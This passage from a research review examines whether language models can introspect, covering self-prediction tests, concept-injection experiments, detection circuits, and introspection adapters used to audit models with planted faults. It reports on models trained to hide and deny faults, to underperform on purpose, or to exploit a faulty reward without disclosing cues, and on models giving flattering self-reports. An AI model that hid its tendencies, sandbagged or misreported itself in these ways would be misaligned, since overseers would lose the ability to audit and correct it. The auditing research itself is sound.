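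The models succeeded only at predicting simple properties of short answers. They could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or detect their own bias towards a user's opinion. The training also did not consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with a copy of the same model.

Binder and colleagues suggest that M1 simulates itself. Given "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of its continuation, it may internally compute "Fuji" and then report the "u". This would explain why it fails to predict its long outputs. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the simulated answer cannot be recovered from the prompt, so the model uses something that a reader of the prompt lacks. But self-simulation would not meet Song, Lederman and colleagues' stricter definition of introspection, because an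 auditor who can run M1 could get the letter with as little computation by giving it the phrase and reading the reply.

To discover in this way that it favours Norwegians, the loan model would have to simulate its decisions on many matched pairs of applicants, which is a much longer computation than finding the second letter of "Fuji".

### Outsiders that resemble the model

Llama and GPT-4o had different makers and training data, so Llama might predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o is less similar to Llama than Llama is to itself. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) proposed a harder test, in which a model must predict itself better than similarity alone would explain. The ideal comparison is a model with the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

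They tested 21 open models, including such twins, without fine-tuning them. One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature, like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model's direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

A model's stated preference comes from asking it which of two sentences is better English, or whether each is acceptable. The researchers correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model, over 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed to some degree.

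Song, Mahowald and Hu found that models were good at telling good sentences from bad ones, both when asked directly and when judged by the probabilities they assigned. But the two measures agreed only weakly, with no correlation above 0.25 even within a single model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. After adjusting for similarity, its answers matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected for any closely similar model. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result, even with random strings of words that have no right answer.

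This is a problem for the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, but the experiment is weaker evidence against introspection in general than the paper's title suggests. "Is this sentence grammatical?" is a question about English, and a model can properly answer it from what it has read about grammar. The experimenters never asked which sentence the model itself would be more likely to write. Near-identical models also agree on most sentences, which leaves few cases where a model could predict itself better than its near-copy could.

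Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models about their own odd behaviours, which had turned up in ordinary conversations. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the experimenters renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such edits, including some that had no effect, and trained models to identify which ones changed the behaviour.

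To test for privileged access, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Qwen predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, and Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. The two models come from different companies, so in this test an outsider did not need to resemble a model closely to predict it as well as it predicted itself. In the main experiments, trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript. The result may not carry over to larger models, since GPT-3.5 also had hardly any advantage in the earlier study. The question is also harder than those Binder and colleagues asked, because the model has to work out its responses to two prompts and compare them.

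Some recent evidence favours privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own behaviour with explanations written by models from other families. A third model predicted the behaviour better from the self-explanations, even when the outside explainer was the stronger model. This also held for Gemma 3 models, which had no private reasoning. However, models from other families are dissimilar to the model being explained, and Song, Mahowald and Hu objected to comparisons with dissimilar models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies on a new benchmark, Introspect-Bench, though the ability does not readily transfer between tasks or models.

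Lindsey reads the earlier results as showing that language models model themselves better than they model others, because each has access to its own learned abstractions. On this reading, the advantage does not show that a model is aware of its own processing. That seems a fair reading of Binder and colleagues' evidence, since a model can use its own mechanisms to produce a prediction without having any description of them.

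### Predicting tendencies across situations

Auditors usually care more about how a model tends to behave than about details such as the second letter of its next answer. Blandfort and Pawar studied such tendencies using nine evaluations, which covered behaviours including demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating for points and breaking an airline's booking rules. Each evaluation had several conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was an academic subject, and the model's rate was how often it gave up a correct answer in that subject when a user disagreed. They correlated predicted rates with measured rates across conditions. Predicting the same rate for every condition scored zero, because it doesn't identify where the behaviour is more common.

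| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own rates on other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the items and asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves from the items, averaged | 0.35 |
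| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Seeing the items helped, but being asked about itself did not. If the answers drew on self-knowledge, they should also have fitted the answering model better than they fitted anyone else. They had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. (The first figure differs slightly from the table because the two analyses average over different sets of results.)

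Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether a model's answers add anything to predictions based on other models' behaviour. Self-reports based on a description added nothing detectable. Predictions based on the items added a little, with a partial correlation of 0.12, mostly from the tests of bias and sycophancy. This might be self-knowledge, or the predictions might reflect something in the items that the average of the other models doesn't capture.

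The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the items.

Frontier models were not clearly better at this. The self-reports of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were only 0.02 more accurate than those of smaller models, with a margin of error from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with scale remains possible. Their predictions from the items also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Several of these models never misbehaved on some of the agentic tests, so there was no misbehaviour to predict on those tests.

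Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour produced large but narrow gains in self-prediction. Four models learned to predict how often they would answer "yes" to questions of a given kind. The researchers tested them on how much more readily they endorse a statement when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". On kinds of question left out of training, the correlation between Gemma's predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

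However, the training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. Qwen2.5-72B's new predictions fitted its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85), so it was still partly predicting its old behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama 3.3 70B, whose behaviour changed most, but the published figures for Llama show the opposite, with 0.74 for the old behaviour and 0.93 for the new.

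They also repeated Binder and colleagues' training, but without an outside model for comparison. Llama's accuracy at predicting its single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Noisy behaviour and badly posed questions

Weak self-prediction might reflect a poor test. If the bank measures approval rates on only a few applications, the rates will vary by chance, and even a model with perfect self-knowledge will seem wrong. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given this noise, and dropped the cases where that maximum was too low. On the typical remaining case, a model that had seen the items reached 27% of the maximum.

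Noise is also a poor explanation because it should affect every predictor, yet other models' behaviour predicted the same noisy rates with a correlation of 0.53. Noise can still hide a small advantage, especially as some evaluations had only seven conditions. The margin of error for the difference between asking about the model and asking about AI agents in general runs from −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage is at most slight on average.

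A more serious limitation is that models often behave alike. On the test of factual knowledge, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing to a prediction. On the airline test the share was about 97%, but the model saw only the start of a long interaction and had to guess the rest. The fairest tests fall between these two, such as tests of sycophancy, where models differ and the question can include everything relevant.

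The wording of the questions could also be at fault, since a model might imagine different situations from the ones in the test. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured behaviour on those. If misunderstanding were the problem, the models' answers should have fitted the new scenarios better than the original ones, but they did so only for demographic bias. Explaining how the test worked did not help either, and it made the models deny discreditable behaviour more firmly.

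Denial accounts for part of the 0.04. In a follow-up on six smaller models, 72% of individual answers were exactly zero when the question was about the model itself, compared with about half when it was about AI agents in general. But, as noted earlier, getting round the denials revealed little about the particular model. One slang prompt got informative admissions on PropensityBench, with a correlation of 0.47, but only from one model.

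After these checks, ignorance explains most of the results better than noise or wording does. The models may still have had usable information about themselves, because any method that asks a model for a rate can only detect information the model is able to put into an answer.

### Acting on confidence without describing it

Psychologists cannot ask animals how sure they are, so they let an animal skip difficult trials and record which ones it skips. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method to language models. In its Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a teammate did on similar questions. It then either answers a question itself or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right answers for the team as possible. A model with access to its own uncertainty should pass the questions it would get wrong to the teammate.

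A model could also pass on questions because they look hard, which an outsider could judge just as well. Ackerman therefore controlled for the topic, the length of the question and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, though the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions.

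A more sensitive measure used the probabilities that models gave to the options in the earlier test, since a model that spread its probability over several options was presumably unsure. For the best model, this spread had a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 with the decision to delegate. The software computes these probabilities after the network's last layer, so the model cannot read them, but an earlier signal related to them could influence its choice.

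To play the game, a network needs only an internal signal that is higher when the network is likely to be right and that makes it more likely to answer. This signal need not affect whether the model says things like "I'm fairly sure". A model could therefore delegate sensibly and still give a stock answer about its confidence, just as Ferrara's models had a signal in their activations that their answers did not reflect.

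The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed a model a question from the earlier test, told it that its previous answer was wrong without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman compared the result with a prompt that said the earlier response had been lost:

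score = (*c* − *n*) / (1 − *n*)

Here *c* is the share of answers that change when the model is told it was wrong, and *n* is the share that change after the neutral prompt. If these are 60% and 20%, the score is 0.5, about the highest any model scored. A model could also raise its score by choosing at random or picking an implausible option. Ackerman ruled out these and similar strategies on both sets of multiple-choice questions for only three models, all from OpenAI.

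The models made poor use of whatever they knew. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised its team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone. Several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Ackerman compared the models only with what a reader could tell from the question, so another model trained on the same record might have predicted their errors equally well.

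Both games test confidence and single answers, but the same design could also test habits. The bank could let the loan model send some applications to a second reviewer and reward it for sending those where changing the nationality would reverse its decision. If the loan model chose these applications better than another model trained on the same decisions, while still reporting that nationality doesn't matter, it would have usable information about its strategy that its self-report leaves out.

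## Whether models notice changes to their internal states

If a model says that it is unsure, or that it is leaning towards rejection, an auditor usually has nothing to check the report against. Researchers address this by altering the model's activations in a known way during a conversation, asking whether it notices anything, and comparing its reply with what they did.

### How concept injection works

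Lindsey calls the method concept injection. To find a direction for the concept of bread, Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words leaves a list of numbers, *v*, for whatever is particular to bread. In a new conversation that has nothing to do with bread, the software adds this list to the activations at the same layer:

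*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the model's ordinary activations at that layer, and *α* sets the strength of the injection.

In the new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey also ran the same text without an injection to count false alarms. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, wrote coherently, and claimed to notice the thought before mentioning the injected word. The last condition excludes cases where the model infers the injection from reading what it has already written about the concept.

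The text is identical with and without the injection, so nobody could get the answer by reading it. In experiments on naturally occurring states, the text itself may reveal the answer. Ji-An and colleagues, for example, sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group of new sentences. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that a simple classifier could predict such groups at least as well as the model from the words alone, before the network had processed them. When they based the groups on an arbitrary direction in the activations, the model did little better than always giving the more common label.

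Noticing an injection also requires more of a model than naming the injected concept. The bread direction makes words about bread more probable, which may be the only reason a model names bread. But it has no obvious link to the idea that a researcher has tampered with a network. To answer yes, the model has to register in some way that its state doesn't fit the conversation.

### Detection in Claude models

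Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials for any of the released Claude models, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. So the model missed most injections, but its reports of them were very likely correct.

Detection worked best when the injection was about two thirds of the way through the network. The model usually failed to detect weak injections. Very strong ones dominated its output, so that it wrote things like "I find poetry as a living breath". With injections in later layers, it sometimes denied any injected thought, mentioned amphitheatres in the next sentence, and only then changed its answer. In one run, injecting the direction for "ocean" affected the model's wording but not its answer to the question: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

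The kind of direction also mattered. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random directions had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only nine in 100.

To test whether injections make a model more inclined to say yes to any question, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. Yes answers did not increase. The model also still detected 18% of injections when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, which meant it could talk about the injected concept without saying yes.

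The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies showed any sign that the model had recognised the injected concept. An auditor who doesn't know what to ask about would have to rely on similarly general questions.

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but among the others, more capable models did not consistently do better. Base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text, gave so many false alarms that none did better than chance. Lindsey also tested versions of Claude trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these gave many false alarms, while others detected injections better than the released versions did. All these models are now old, and Lindsey warns that they varied in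 too many ways for the comparison to show why some did better than others.

### Whether the model meant what it said

Lindsey also tested a more natural use of internal information. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated answer, such as "bread", at the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident.

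When Lindsey injected the bread direction while the model was reading the original sentence, before the prefill, the model more often accepted "bread" as its own choice. Injecting a different word's direction, or injecting the bread direction after the prefill, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared, and not only on the fact that "bread" makes no sense in the conversation.

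The model accepted the word and also invented a reason for it. A loan model might likewise be right that it had been leaning towards rejection, but wrong about why. This effect was strongest when the injection was made slightly over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts did not produce it, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

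### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's criterion counts a success only when the model both notices an injection and names the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated these abilities. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and left out incoherent replies:

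| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of correct naming at any layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Qwen guessed a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of these guesses were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete, pleasant things, with no evident connection to the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "flour" for bread.

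Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without access to what it is, then guess. On their account, a correct guess comes from the injection itself, which keeps pushing the model towards the word as it writes. Three further experiments support this:

- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it nearly as often, but mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in a middle or late layer.
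- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35.
- When they replaced the model's "Ok" early in the conversation with the injected word, naming improved more than detection at every layer. The largest gain in naming for Qwen was from 6.1% to 23.8%.

The last result is weaker evidence than the others, because the replacement puts the correct answer in the text. Detection also rose at most layers, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two abilities.

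This account resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often know they have made a choice but supply its cause from general knowledge. However, it may not hold for every model. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. Gemma 3 27B named the injected concept 31.3% of the time when asked about its thoughts, but only 3.3% of the time under the same injection when asked for the first word that came to mind. If the injection had only made the model more likely to say the word, it should have affected both answers. But of the models that followed the second instruction, only Gemma showed this difference.

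Lederman and Mahowald's controls also cast doubt on some of the detection. Lindsey's unrelated questions would not reveal a tendency to say yes to odd questions about experiments on minds, so the two researchers asked questions of that kind. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Lederman and Mahowald then concentrated on layers where this did not happen. Even there, in one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the question about its own injection than to any of these, so it does seem to detect some injections. But part of the headline rate probably comes from a willingness to agree with strange suggestions.

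In smaller models, a general tendency to answer yes after an injection may explain the whole effect. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to say yes when asked about injected thoughts, but no more so than when asked questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" They add that much larger models may not have this problem.

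### Injected thoughts and strange prompts

A model may be able to tell that its state is unusual without knowing that someone has altered its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, unusual states and altered activations always occurred together. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which nothing was injected but the prompt urged the model to be obsessed with a concept, with lines such as "Everything you say must be related to" that concept.

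When they could report only an injected thought or no injected thought, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected many injections with few false alarms on ordinary prompts, much as Claude had. But they also often reported an injected thought on the gaslight trials. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With this option available, Llama's answers were close to chance and favoured injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had been done. Gemma 3 27B also passed the two-option test and failed the three-option one.

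These failures show that the models' reports do not specifically track interventions on their activations. They are harder to interpret as evidence about introspection. A model could identify the gaslight trials by reading the prompt, so one that fails to do so may be bad at the task for reasons unrelated to its access to internal states. An earlier version of the paper lists layer 2 of about 80 as the best injection layer for Llama. An injection that early in the network may have much the same effect as a change to the text, which would make the two especially hard to distinguish.

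Singh and colleagues also argue that no score on such tests could establish introspection in a strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own states as such. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The program would be highly accurate, but we would not call what it does self-monitoring. Researchers need evidence of how the network produces the report to distinguish such a rule from introspection.

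*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an unusual state can itself be introspective if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. This part of the dispute is about definitions. A bank could use an alarm that responds to any unusual state, whether or not that counts as introspection, but its staff would have to investigate the cause.

### The circuit behind the answer

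In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism by which Gemma 3 27B detects concepts injected into its internal states. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 39% of the injections, with no false alarms.

Macar and colleagues found that the model answers "No" by default. Some features in its later layers, which they call gates, push it towards "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of other features just after the injection point each respond to changes in a particular direction. These features, called evidence carriers, each have a weak effect, but together they suppress the gates, and the model can then answer "Yes".

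They tested this by changing the gates directly. Returning the most important gates to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a run without an injection made the model claim to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates had less effect on naming. When the experimenters started the model's reply by saying that it had detected a thought and let the model finish, returning the gates to normal reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and naming also worked best with injections at different layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that the two are largely separate.

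The circuit does more than push the model towards answering yes. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between them, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, the model could detect at most one of the two injections. It detected both for 23.3% of pairs.

The experiment does not settle whether the circuit detects tampering in particular or anything unusual. Researchers could test this by measuring the same gates while the model reads one of Singh and colleagues' gaslight prompts. If the gates switch off then too, the circuit detects unusual things in general.

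Macar and colleagues also traced when the ability appears, using OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. It appeared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. They then repeated this stage with variations, starting from the version that had only had supervised fine-tuning:

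| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating only the better answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the pairs shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Training on pairs from any single subject area produced at least some of the effect, so the ability to detect injections seems to be a side effect of learning to tell better answers from worse ones. Training also changed self-reports without scoring them when Betley and colleagues' models described their risk-seeking behaviour. The ability is modest, though, as the model both detected and named the injected concept in only 7% of trials after DPO.

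### Information that does not reach the answer

Some of the missed detections are failures to report. Developers train chat models to deny having thoughts or inner states, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this training also suppresses correct answers. They removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. With a weaker injection than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model evidently had the information in many cases where it said no.

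This change was not specific to injected thoughts, so the improvement suggests, as with candour training on unrelated subjects, that the model already had a path from the information to its words. Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to improve reports of injections. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of its training, with no false alarms. The vector helped even when they injected the concept at a later layer than the vector, which suggests that it mostly strengthened existing machinery rather than building a new path.

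Lederman and Mahowald found signs of suppression without changing the models. They examined trials where the model had answered "no" and calculated what the output would have been if it had come from an earlier layer. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. The ratio fell again in the late layers.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overrate the presence of information. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) separately measured whether information was present in OLMo 3 32B and whether the model could report it, at different points in training. The model read nine numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", while the researchers altered its activations during one of them. It then had to say which one. This format avoids a bias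 towards answering yes, and chance accuracy is 11.1%. On the same trials, the researchers trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model would answer.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The gap between the probe and the model's answers in the first row doesn't show that the model lacked a path specifically for reports about itself. At 8.4 billion tokens, the model was very early in training and may not have understood the question at all. The probe also learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples.

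The injection was also four times the size of the model's typical activations and entered at the first layer. Rubin and colleagues chose this setting because the released model answered best with it. When they injected at layer 6, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. An auditor who tried only layer 6 would have judged the model much less capable than one who tried only the first layer.

Even networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, carry some information about which sentence was altered. When Rubin and colleagues altered one of nine sentences in such networks, a probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% 256 tokens later. A successful probe may therefore show only that changes leave traces in later activations. It does not show that the model uses those traces, or that a model that reports them could also report less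 obvious facts about its computation.

A better example of unreported information would be a state that also affects what a model does. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a direction for pain into models. It changed their behaviour and remained detectable in the activations where the answer forms, but the models hardly ever reported it. Across all the ways of asking, the only excess in reports over matched controls was 2.2 percentage points. The models could be trained to name the state without error, much as Ferrara's fine-tuned model learned to report changes to its computation. Since this training targeted the report itself, the models may have had no path from the state to a report beforehand.

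### From a momentary state to a lasting strategy

These experiments concern a network's state at one moment, whereas a strategy is a disposition that the weights produce over many cases. The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found responds to departures from the model's normal state. Once training has taught the loan model to favour Norwegians, doing so is part of its normal state, so approving one does not trigger the mechanism. A model could therefore detect every injected thought and still fail to report its preference for Norwegians.

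The model could notice that nationality was affecting one decision without knowing its approval rates. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, it might not even identify nationality as the influence. It would sense that something was unusual and then guess a plausible factor. For a lender, that guess would probably be debt, as it was "apple" in their study.

A model's failure to notice injections also doesn't show that it can't report its strategies. Bozoukov and colleagues added a constant vector to a model's activations, which is the same operation as concept injection, and the model correctly described itself as taking risks. They asked about its attitude to risk, not about tampering, so the vector only had to influence the model's self-description as well as its choices. The model did not have to recognise that its state had changed.

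Lindsey suggests extending injection from single words to preferences and behavioural tendencies. With the loan model, researchers could look for a vector that reproduces its preference for Norwegians and add it to the original model in half of the conversations. In every conversation, they would ask whether the model would treat two matching applicants differently. They would also need vectors for other preferences, to check that the model was not just agreeing with a suggestion. If it named the right preference before making any decisions, it would be reporting a disposition, though a temporary one. Researchers could then train the same preference into the weights and see whether the model still reported it once it was part of the model's normal state.

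## Training models to report, and what audits can conclude

When a model fails to name a preference it acquired in training, an auditor can try to train it to report its own behaviour. This training has to exclude the preference under investigation, because a model trained to say "I favour Norwegians" will say so whether or not it is true. If training on other behaviours leads the model to describe this one, the information was already in its weights, and the strategy was reportable even though the model had not reported it. A failure is much less informative, because the training may have been inadequate.

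### One adapter for many models

*Introspection Adapters* tried this on a large scale, fine-tuning several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each on examples of a known behaviour. One copy always chose the cheapest home, another downplayed fire risks, and another added mistakes when asked to fix spelling. For some behaviours, the paper also removed any statement of the rule from the examples, so that the copies could not learn a description by imitation. Models can sometimes describe such tendencies without help (see "Behaviours taught by example that models can name"), but here they seldom did. In tests on three sizes of Qwen3, unaided models described their planted behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time.

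Each copy's behaviour sits in its own small adapter. The researchers then trained one further adapter, which all the copies shared. At each step, the software added it to a few copies, asked them questions such as whether they had any unusual characteristics, and adjusted it to make the correct descriptions more probable. For copy *i*, training reduces:

loss = −log p(*d*ᵢ | *q*; *M* + Δᵢ + *A*)

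Here *M* is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that gives copy *i* its behaviour, *q* is the question and *d*ᵢ is the description of that behaviour. *A* is the shared adapter, the only part that training changes. Since *A* is the same for every copy and the questions don't reveal the behaviour, only Δᵢ can determine which description is right. To audit a new model built from *M*, the auditor adds *A* to it and asks the same kind of question.

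Models with this adapter also report behaviours they do not have. To reduce these false reports, the researchers added a stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The same method gave OLMo its ability to detect injected concepts. The researchers set aside a tenth of the behaviours, collected the adapter's reports on the model copies that had them, and had another language model score each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. In some pairs, the preferred answer was a report that scored at least 7, and the other was a report that scored at least 2 points lower. In other pairs, the true description was preferred to a description of an unrelated behaviour. This stage made the reports more accurate on behaviours like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

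The hardest tests used models with different behaviours from the training copies, often acquired in different ways. AuditBench, for example, is a set of 56 models trained to have faults, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and not to confess them. An AI agent investigates each model with an auditing tool and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the fault is right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter's lead is modest given that the method requires training hundreds of models first, though the finished adapter takes little compute to apply.

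| Models tested | What the adapter got them to report | What the reports left out or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 56 AuditBench models | The planted fault, at least once, in 50 models | Any correct description in the other 6 |
| 9 models trained to answer harmful requests in code | That they comply with harmful requests, at least once, in 7 models | The code |
| A model trained to please the system that scores it | 16 of its 52 planted behaviours (2 without the adapter) | The aim behind them |
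| 2 models trained to underperform on purpose | Some form of deliberate underperformance, in 33.0% of answers | When they underperform |

The omission of the code is consistent with earlier evidence that models report their behaviour more readily than its trigger. The researchers point out that the codes' names appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning, so the models were never trained to produce them.

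The reports about underperformance are the most promising results but also the least well supported. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify these two models reliably. But with the adapter, AuditBench models with quite different faults also claimed to underperform in 15.8% of answers, and the researchers had no harmless models of the same kind for comparison. They list false positives as a main limitation. When they applied the adapter to the original Llama, which had no planted behaviour, many of the behaviours it reported came from the training set.

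### A report or a classification

The method could work in two ways, and the researchers do not claim that it produces introspection. The adapter might help the model put into words something it already has in usable form. Or it might act as a classifier that detects traces fine-tuning leaves in the activations, matches them to the nearest behaviour in the adapter's training set, and uses the model only to write out the label.

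Some of the errors look like those of a classifier choosing among behaviours from its training data. The reports from the two underperforming models typically described answering certain questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. Neither model had such a rule, but some models in the adapter's training set did. The mix of behaviours in training also affects accuracy. On AuditBench, adapters trained without a set of harmless role-playing models gave correct reports 40.5% of the time on average, compared with 25.6% for those trained with it. Training on many harmless models evidently made the adapters less likely to report harm, even though the models under examination were the same.

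However, results with very small adapters suggest that the adapter adds rather little. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 69% of the full adapter's performance. A single constant vector, which could not store hundreds of descriptions, more than doubled the unaided rate of correct reports, so much of the ability to report must have come from the model itself, as in Bozoukov and colleagues' experiments. But the unaided rate was low, and the larger adapters' advantage may come from the kind of matching that a vector cannot do.

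Both accounts may therefore be partly right. Researchers could separate them by training an outside model on the same descriptions, with the copies' activations as input, and comparing its reports with the adapter's. The tools that read internals on AuditBench are not a fair substitute because they were not trained on the same set of models.

The bank could use the adapter in either case, but would have to expect different failures. A classifier given an unfamiliar strategy will report a familiar one, so the loan model might report favouring the young because several models in the training set favoured them. One precaution is to ask the model about a specific behaviour. In a further experiment, the researchers added yes-or-no questions about named behaviours to the training, and the resulting adapter was right over 90% of the time about whether a model had the behaviour. An auditor could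 then ask about Norwegians, Danes and Swedes in turn.

The choice between the two accounts matters more for the question of what models *cannot* report. If the adapter classifies, its success shows that the weights carry traces of the strategy, but not that the model could have reported it. The AuditBench models had been trained to deny their faults, so the adapter may mostly have undone that training. But the Qwen copies had no such training and still described themselves correctly less than 10% of the time without the adapter, so undoing denial can't be the whole effect. Larger copies did no better without the adapter but gained much more from it. On behaviours that were not in the adapter's training data, accuracy was 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% with 14 billion. Larger models therefore seem to contain more information that a report could use, though they are no more likely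 to report it on their own.

### Admissions taught before reward

With introspection adapters, researchers ask a finished model about its tendencies. Turpin and colleagues instead intervened before reinforcement learning, using a method they call verbalization fine-tuning. They wanted the model to disclose what influenced each answer as it learned to exploit those influences.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and looked for cases where the cue changed the model's answer but its reasoning didn't mention the cue. For each case, they took the reasoning the model had written *without* the cue and had Claude Sonnet 4 edit it as little as possible so that it acknowledged the cue and ended in the wrong answer. They then fine-tuned Llama on these edited texts, mixed with examples in which a cue had made no difference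 and examples without any cue. This stage used only two of their seven kinds of cue.

Reinforcement learning followed, with a deliberately faulty reward. On 90% of the questions there was a cue, and the model earned reward for the wrong answer it pointed to. On the rest there was no cue, and the correct answer earned reward. The content of the reasoning did not count. Their main measure is the share of all answers that follow a cue without disclosing it:

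undisclosed = (1 − admission rate) × rate of following the cue

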